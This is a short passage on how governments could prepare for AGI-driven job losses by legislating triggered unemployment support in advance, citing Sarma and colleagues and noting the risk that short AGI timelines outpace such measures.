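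Governments can make triggers safer by doing the slow work first. Sarma and colleagues note that a country needs years to pass laws and set up systems for supporting people who lose their jobs, so it should build these before large job losses begin. A parliament could, for example, approve higher unemployment payments now and have them start only if unemployment passes a certain level. This approach doesn't help if AGI arrives within the next few years, as some leaders of AI companies expect. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their recommended preparations might then not be ready in time, and advise governments to start at once with whatever they can finish soonest.
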